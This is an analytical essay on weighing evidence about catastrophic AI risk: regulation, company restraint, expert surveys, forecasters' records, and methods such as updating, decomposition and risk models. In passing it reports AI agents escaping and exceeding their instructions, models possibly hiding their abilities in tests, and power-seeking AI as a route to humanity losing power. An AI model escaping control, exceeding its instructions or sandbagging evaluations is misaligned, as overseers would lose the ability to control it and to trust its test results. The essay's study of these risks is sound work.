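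SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine is also small for these companies. Anthropic could pay it by selling about 12,000 of the 980 million shares in its offering. Because the law penalizes developers for breaking their commitments, it gives them a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

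The EU's powers are much stronger on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian maximum. Until the Commission uses these powers against a developer, an assessor should record them as in force but not yet enforced. Enacted rules can also be delayed. The EU had planned to apply its duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026, but days beforehand a new law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

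The June directive restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and had the quickest effect of the five. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the White House had flagged a security vulnerability, that Anthropic disputed its severity, and that the resulting export controls forced the Fable and Mythos models offline. The US government therefore doesn't need a new AI law to act against a leading company. But the models were back within three weeks. An export rule also addresses misuse by foreigners more than loss of control, because the developer can keep running the model itself. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it.

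An assessor can discount a measure for each stage it still has to pass. If a newly announced rule has a 50% chance of becoming law, then an 80% chance of coming into force unweakened, and then a 30% chance that anyone enforces it when it matters, it has a 12% chance of making a difference. If enforcement would cut the chance that safeguards fail from 25% to 20%, the announcement should lower her estimate by 0.6 percentage points, to 24.4%. Once the rule is in force unweakened, only enforcement is still uncertain, and the estimate falls to 23.5%.

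### Will voluntary restraint last?

Optimists can describe 2026 as a system correcting itself. OpenAI found that its agents were escaping, stopped, repaired its defences and restarted. It also withheld a model that exceeded its instructions. Anthropic risked losing revenue on Mythos. Accidents are expensive for the companies that cause them, customers want agents that follow instructions, and employees and outside critics complain when standards fall. On this view, restraint will grow as the dangers become more obvious, much as airlines became safer after crashes.

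Pessimists think competition is weakening the commitments. Anthropic abandoned its most demanding promise, and OpenAI's full halt lasted 11 days. Anthropic has also told investors that it has committed to buying roughly $518 billion of computing capacity over the long term, which it can pay for only by selling more AI. Bengio told Transformer in February that industry commitments had expanded but that efforts to reduce the risks were falling behind the models' abilities. Companies' requests to governments can also seem modest compared with their warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Amodei for proposing to begin with transparency laws and leave stricter rules for later, even though he expected powerful AI within one or two years.

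The comparison with airlines is the weakest part of the optimists' case, since it assumes that the industry can survive its early accidents and learn from them. Their case is stronger for faults that show up early and hurt the company responsible. Market pressure gives developers much less reason to prevent a harm that is unlikely in any given year and would fall mostly on other people.

Short pauses can't settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect them. A better test would be a case where a developer lacks adequate safeguards for a new model while a rival is already selling a comparable one. If the developer held its model back for more than three months, it would be making a sacrifice that none of the decisions of 2026 clearly required. An optimist might put the chance of such a delay in that situation at 50%, and a pessimist at 10%. A delay that long would then multiply the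 odds in favour of the optimists by 5, and an earlier release would multiply them by about 0.56.

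## Using expert forecasts and checking their record

Expert forecasts can give a probability of catastrophe, while tests, incidents and company decisions each provide evidence about part of how one could happen, without giving a probability. But the median answers in surveys published in 2026 ranged from 2% to about 50% for what sounds like the same danger, so an assessor needs to know who answered, what they were asked, and how well such people have forecast AI before.

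### The panel survey of May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that answers a new set of questions about once a month. When the panel began in 2025, it had over 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

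For one question, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, which the Institute defines as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. They answered it for different scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
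|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. If the risk is constant within each period, the rapid figures imply a chance of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards. At those rates, a few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence for or against the forecasts.

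In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30%. Experts disagreed about this share partly because they disagreed about what to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it will be involved in nearly every path to disaster. Two people could expect the same engineered pandemic with the same probability and still report different AI risks if only one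 of them attributes it to the model that helped the attackers.

Respondents gave far higher probabilities to a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both thought there was an even chance of it coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall probability of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

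Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyber attack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They ranked military systems next and deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. If faulty software blacked out a region and killed 60 people, the forecast would have come true, but the event would provide little evidence about engineered pandemics or systems that escape control.

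Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. This did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it still gives an assessor some evidence about whether governments will act against a dangerous model.

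All these answers came before the attack on Hugging Face in July and the disclosures and pauses that followed. The Institute announced that its next survey would cover the benefits of AI. Before quoting these medians, an assessor should check whether a later survey has repeated the catastrophe question.

### Combining the two scenarios

The panel's figures are conditional forecasts, so an assessor has to supply her own probability of rapid progress to get a single number. If she treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, the calculation is:

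risk by 2100 = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and new evidence about AI research then persuades her to raise it to 60%:

- Before: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%
- After: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

Her probability of rapid progress has tripled, but her estimate of the risk has not quite doubled. With these inputs, her estimate can't exceed 10%, whatever she learns about the speed of AI progress. It could go higher only if she decided that the experts are too optimistic about the outcome of rapid progress. The formula also leaves out scenarios between these two, which may well be the most likely.

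Using group medians in this way gives only an approximation, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Three invented experts show how far off it can be:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Own overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |
| Expert B | 20% | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Expert C | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
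| Median | 20% | 10% | 2% | 6.4% |

Combining the three medians gives 3.6%, which is lower than any expert's own estimate of the overall risk. Calculating the overall risk for each expert and then taking the median avoids this problem. For a reader who has only the published medians, 3.6% and 6.8% are rough figures, and the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The table's forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress, so they do not measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. An expert who imagines a world of rapid progress also infers other things about it, such as fierce competition between companies. Suppose half of possible worlds contain an AI race, and progress is rapid in 90% of the worlds with a race and 10% of those without one. Suppose also that the risk is 11% in every world with a race and 1% in every other world, whatever the speed. Nine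 in ten rapid worlds then have a race, so their average risk is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. The same calculation for the slow worlds, where one in ten has a race, gives 2%. These averages match the panel's figures, yet in this example slowing AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk at all.

The panellists cited the shortage of time to adapt as a cause, so speed probably accounts for some of the difference, but the survey doesn't show how much.

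### Who answers

Other groups have given much higher figures.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Institute's panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
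| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same question as the AI researchers | About 50% |

The safety leaders were 59 attendees of the invitation-only 2026 Summit on Existential Security who agreed to share their answers. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine gave 70% or more. People who think the danger is small have little reason to make a career of preventing it, and the organisers would be unlikely to invite them. If only people who arrived at 20% or more after studying the arguments entered the field, a survey of the field would find a median of at least 20%, however weak the arguments were.

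One attendee objected that the organisers had partly chosen guests who already shared a set of ideas, and had given them influential memos based on the same ideas. The organisers accepted the first point but thought the memos had less effect, because they expected many guests had thought about these questions before the survey. The 25% still has some value despite the selection, since specialists may worry more because they know more, as toxicologists might about a particular poison. But the survey can't show how much of the figure comes from knowledge and how much from the choice of guests.

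The Harvard audience is a more extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted its question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The paper's main suggested explanation is self-selection, since people chose to attend, but it also mentions two more years of AI progress, a small change to the question, and the use of bands instead of free answers.

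Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade warned that it found people through its contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

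The broadest sample comes from the survey that AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI venues, whatever their views on risk. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Of those who answered a question about extinction or disempowerment, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. The mean was 18%, compared with a median of 10%, because a minority gave very high answers.

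About 10% of the people invited replied, so the views of those who didn't could change the result a great deal. If 30% of them would have given a chance of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32% instead of 51%. AI Impacts also thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. That could bias the result in either direction.

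In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. This is below the 51% that AI Impacts found nearly two years earlier, but it doesn't show that researchers have become less worried, because the questions differed and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points even if it is random. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, which suggests that many people expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of a terrible one.

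*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a "new survey" in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the Cybernews survey, almost 40% wanted to slow it and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, about 55% in total. The two reports probably describe the same survey, so an assessor should count them once unless evidence shows they are separate.

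### What the question asks

AI Impacts has also shown that forecasts depend heavily on how a question is worded. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Although the questions sound almost equivalent, the median dates for a 50% chance in the 2024 survey were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. In the 2023 survey the difference was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Someone who quotes only one of the results can therefore make the same group of researchers seem to expect full automation within 20 years or towards the end of the century.

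Questions about risk often combine extinction with disempowerment, and people understand disempowerment differently. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely and might not make the future bad. Someone with this view could give a high answer to the combined question while expecting few deaths, so the safety leaders' 25% is not an estimate of the probability that AI kills over 10% of humanity.

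Forecasts also depend on what counts as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of 24 types of risk, they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. A million deaths or $100 billion of damage was enough to count, and the severity scale also included harm to rights and democracy, which may help explain why these forecasts sound far more alarming than those of the Institute's panel.

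Open questions can give yet another impression. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because a researcher can take a one-in-ten risk seriously and still spend more time worrying about fraud or surveillance.

Survey writers can misreport what their own survey asked. In its first panel report, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the survey had instead asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

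A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 80% sure that he will win the election. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid. The scenario that most closely matches what happens can also be inaccurate. The Institute revised the report to describe the predicted votes.

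The error matters for the two-scenario calculation, which requires a probability of rapid progress. The experts never gave that probability, and mistaking the 23% for it would produce a risk of about 3.8% by 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

Once assessors know what forecasters meant, they can check whether the forecasters tend to be right. The best evidence comes from the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. Estimates for extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of answers and the few people who answered zero.

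Nobody can check those answers yet, but 38 of the 172 questions have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the 38 concerned AI performance: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

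| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes are not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models drove them all. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If we instead treat them as a single surprise and use the average of each column, the ratio is about 2.5. The true ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer 2.5.

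On other subjects, forecasters expected too much change. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Superforecasters came closer in both cases. They seem to have generally expected less technological change than experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate for climate technology but less accurate for AI.

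Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule.

Simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which a rule that always predicts no change gets right automatically. The same rule would predict no AI catastrophe every year and be right until one happened. Trend lines are a good guide to next year's test scores, but they can't forecast catastrophes in the same way because there is no series of past catastrophes to extend.

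The Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither the worried participants nor the sceptics can claim that accurate forecasters tend to agree with them.

Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run risk, because a short record measures skill poorly. Luck affects the scores and can hide a real relationship. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If that share were a tenth and the true correlation were 0.4 (both invented figures), we would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.13. Even with 169 people, a correlation that small would usually be indistinguishable from zero.

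### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some prominent forecasters have made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 48, and the final events would happen in the spring of 2029.

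That projection assumes a constant pace, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the pace increased in 2026. The grading also covers less than a year and a single scenario. A scenario has to give one date for each event, which can make its authors seem more confident than they are. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's own 80% range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

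People made the tournament forecasts in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT, whereas *AI 2027* came out when rapid progress was already obvious, so the two don't show that the truth always lies midway between cautious and bold forecasters. Some more recent forecasts have again proved too slow. In 2025, only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, but GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of its hardest tier in September 2026. A quarter of the experts surveyed in 2025 also gave no more than a 30% chance to AI substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of them, so if OpenAI's proof holds, AI has done this 14 years before that date. But these are conspicuous cases, and we would have to grade all the panel's forecasts to establish how often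 it errs.

### What the records can change

Forecasters' track records help in judging how fast AI will improve. An assessor who relied on the superforecasters of 2022 has reason to raise her probability of rapid progress and to check her expectations about next year's models against a trend line. She also has reason to prefer the median forecast of a large group to one person's forecast, even a famous insider's.

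But she should not apply the 2022 correction to superforecasters' current forecasts, because they have already raised them, and raising them again might correct the same mistake twice. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expects.

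The records are much weaker evidence of how dangerous rapid progress would be. Superforecasters gave only 9.7% to things that happened, but this does not justify multiplying their risk estimates by ten, because that factor comes from four related questions about test scores. A catastrophe also depends on people's intentions, access to the means of harm and the failure of safeguards, and none of the four questions tested forecasts of those. In the calculation with two scenarios, the record is a reason to revise the 20% chance of rapid progress, but not the 10% risk that experts attach to it.

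A poor record of predicting AI progress doesn't justify ignoring people who give low estimates of catastrophic risk. They could have underestimated the technology and still be right that institutions will respond in time, while experts who foresaw the progress could be wrong about its consequences.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but a "no" would hardly help to choose between the forecasts, because it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

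## Calculating how far an estimate should move

Surveys and track records give an assessor other people's estimates. To form her own, she has to decide how much each finding should change it. People use three main methods to do this.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct updating | A starting estimate and a likelihood ratio for each finding | A new probability of the same event | Overlapping evidence, and ratios that nobody can check |
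| Decomposition | A probability for each step towards a catastrophe | The probability of that one path | Missing paths, and small errors that multiply |
| Quantitative risk model | Scenarios, test scores and experts' estimates | A range of losses per year | Scenarios nobody imagined, and guesses inside a precise-looking model |

### Direct updating

Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio is quick, so it suits someone who wants to record small changes as news arrives. But the ratio must apply to the event they are estimating, and few findings are directly about a catastrophe.

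In the earlier example, an assessor went from 20% to 69% confident that a model tends to knowingly attack outsiders, after an incident with a likelihood ratio of 9. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with that tendency and 1% without it, her estimate of catastrophe rises only from 2.8% to 7.2%, which multiplies her odds by 2.7. If she had applied the ratio of 9 directly to the 2.8%, she would have reached 21%.

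An analyst can go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose her estimate starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 8 and raise her estimate to about 30%. If she has instead read three reports of one finding, the odds only double, and her estimate should rise to about 9.5%.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. After the attack on Hugging Face, readers saw news stories, OpenAI's technical report, an outside investigation and worried comments from experts. The news stories mostly repeated one another, but the investigation added new evidence about the agents' reasoning. For each new item, a reader can ask how many times more probable it is if the danger is real than if it isn't, given everything she has already counted. If three items have ratios of 2, 1.3 and 1.1, her estimate rises from 5%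 to about 13%.

### News that reaches the assessor selectively

An assessor can count every item correctly and still be misled if she sees only some of the results. Imagine ten independent tests, each with a 60% chance of an alarming result if models are dangerous and a 40% chance if they aren't. An alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a reassuring one has a ratio of 0.67. Six tests come out alarming and four reassuring. Three people who all start at 5% follow different sources:

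| Results seen | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.25 | 10.6% |
| Only the six alarming ones | 11.4 | 37.5% |
| Only the four reassuring ones | 0.20 | 1.0% |

The second and third readers did the arithmetic correctly for what they saw, but they treated a selected set of results as a complete one. If someone's feed shows one alarming result whenever ten tests produce at least one, seeing that result is almost no evidence that the models are dangerous, because the feed would show one over 99% of the time whether or not they were.

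The best remedy for selective reporting is to choose a list of tests or sources in advance and record every result. An assessor who can't do this can at least ask how many similar tests someone probably ran, and whether she would have heard about a dull result.

### Allowing for an unreliable source

Once an assessor has graded a source, she can use the grade to shrink the likelihood ratio. Let r be the chance that the source's report reflects a sound test. If the test is sound, it would produce this result with probability a if the hypothesis is true and b if it is false. If it isn't sound, the source would publish the claim with probability c either way. Then:

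likelihood ratio = (r × a + (1 − r) × c) / (r × b + (1 − r) × c)

With a at 80%, b at 8% and c at 50%, a sound test has a ratio of 10. Doubt about the source reduces it quickly:

| Chance that the report is sound | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 34% |
| 90% | 6.3 | 25% |
| 70% | 3.4 | 15% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 11% |

Doubt about the source also limits how strong any report from it can be as evidence. If the test never gave a false alarm, so that b is zero, a positive result would be conclusive to a reader who fully trusted the source, but at 90% soundness the ratio would be only about 15.

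Repeated reports from one source share this weakness. If a source's reports are either all sound or all unsound, with a 90% chance that they are sound, three separate findings from it have a combined ratio of about 37. Multiplying their individual ratios of 6.3 would give about 250.

### Splitting the risk into steps

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several easier ones. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made public in 2021. It breaks the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways into a series of steps, and estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

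| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
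| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Readers can use the table to see where two people disagree and to apply new evidence to the step it concerns. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into separate claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Research on evaluation awareness is relevant to that claim, though it provides little evidence about the final outcome. If someone who accepted all of Carlsmith's figures raised the probability of the fourth step from 65% to 90% because of the incidents of 2026, the overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.1%.

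However, small changes to the individual probabilities compound. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, doubles the overall estimate to just over 10%. Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 46% chance in questions like these. Carlsmith called his numbers "subjective, unstable", and in a May 2022 update he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

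People also tend to forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. When several things have already gone wrong, the next is usually more likely to go wrong too. If two steps each have a 40% chance overall, but the second has a 70% chance if the first happens, the chance of both is 28%. Multiplying the two overall figures would give 16%.

Dividing a scenario into many steps can by itself lower the estimate. Someone reluctant to go above 90% for any step will get at most 53% from six steps and 31% from eleven. Sceptics can reply that a vivid story has the opposite effect, because it makes people overlook how many things have to happen. Both biases are real, so the calculation is worth repeating with fewer, broader steps to see whether the answer changes much.

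The product also covers only one path to catastrophe. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises, though he admitted that this adjustment was especially unprincipled. His figure leaves out misuse, so it isn't an estimate of all catastrophic risk from AI.

### When the steps are themselves uncertain

An assessor may be unsure of a probability by a factor of ten or more. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates split the risk into steps, carried this kind of uncertainty through the calculation, and got a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argued that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

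Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The ordinary average is 10.1%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is 2%. The geometric mean better describes a typical value on a scale of orders of magnitude. But someone who has to act before learning which figure is correct faces a 10.1% chance of catastrophe, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%. Bates's point is more useful for deciding what to investigate, since learning which figure is correct would change the estimate a great deal.

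### Risk models built from scenarios

Engineers in other industries combine steps like these with data on how often parts fail. Aviation rules in the United States, for instance, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to bring similar methods to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack roughly as:

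attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers first estimate each factor for a world without AI help, using case histories and crime data. They then choose a benchmark and ask experts what each factor would be if a given task from it were the hardest a model could reliably solve. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges and combines them into a distribution of possible losses.

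In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make five attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $10 million of damage per success, which causes $100 million of damage a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, attempts per group to six, the success rate to 3% and damage per success to $12 million, annual damage rises to $324 million. The total more than triples even though no factor grows by more than half. A test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

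*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. AI models available in October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of them. Human experts gave estimates for only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Nine experts took part, and each had to give about 50 estimates with reasons. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model play five different cybersecurity experts.

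The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk in the ransomware scenario could differ more than tenfold. They mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so three quantities that are each 70% lower give a total that is 97% lower.

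In the remaining two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that existing tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI, which removed some very large losses from the average, so part of the apparent reduction may come from the method. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

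Several of the method's limits matter especially for catastrophes. Murray and colleagues expect it to understate risks where rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and suggest modelling those separately. For simplicity, they assume that no route outside the model can succeed, and they don't estimate total risk. They also warn that if AI models hide their abilities in tests, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

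The factors may also rise and fall together. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, AI helps attackers greatly, and there are 250 groups with a 5% success rate. In the other, AI barely helps them, and there are 50 groups with a 1% success rate. The averages are 150 groups and 3%, as in the example above. But the expected damage is $468 million, 44% more than the $324 million we get by multiplying the averages, because there are more groups when the success rate is higher.

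Researchers can check some of the results against real events, which is an advantage over a bare probability. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark. Security companies should be able to see a rise that large. If it doesn't come, the researchers will have reason to revise the model.

### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

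Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that no one can do this for frontier AI because people use it for almost anything. The European Union's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the field has no consensus on what that is.

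*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. The separation matters because people who have spent weeks making a disaster believable may overestimate its probability.

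The US government has required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack with a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, with the date, street corner and wind direction specified. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

A scenario with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $500 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. Adding a second scenario with the same probability and cost doubles the total, although the world is no more dangerous than before. An assessor comparing two years' totals should therefore check whether the scenarios became more probable or more scenarios were added.

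Insurers can estimate the cost of a contaminated city block much better than the chance that someone will contaminate it. They would have little data on either the cost or the chance of an AI system escaping control. The proposal should improve estimates of damage before it produces reliable probabilities.

### A forecast that rose from 3.38% to 17.42%

A 2025 forum post put the chance of "doom" from AI at 3.38%. In 2026 the same writer raised the estimate to 17.42%. Most of the increase came from a change of method, as the writer acknowledged, rather than from the year's news.

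The model uses eleven claims, any one of which would block the path to doom if true, such as that highly capable AI isn't coming soon, or that people will be able to stop a misaligned system. The estimated chance that all eleven are false rose from about 37.5% in 2025 to 42.2% in 2026, an increase in the odds by a factor of about 1.2. Continued AI improvement seemed more likely than it had a year earlier, which raised the estimate. But people also seemed more likely to respond to warnings, because the year's incidents had attracted so much attention from companies and officials, and this partly offset the increase.

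In 2025, the writer lowered the model's answer for three reasons: earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and AI developers and officials with inside knowledge did not seem alarmed. In 2026, the writer dropped the first and last reasons and accounted for the superforecasters' estimates with a weighted average, giving them 60% of the weight and the model 40%.

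We can separate the two changes by applying each year's method to each year's model:

| | 2025 model (37.5%) | 2026 model (42.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| 2026 method | 15.5% | 17.4% |

The 4.1% estimate comes from treating all the 2025 reductions as a single division of the odds by about 17, and the 15.5% estimate comes from using the superforecasters' 2026 figure. The change in the model adds less than two percentage points under either method, while the change of method adds at least twelve.

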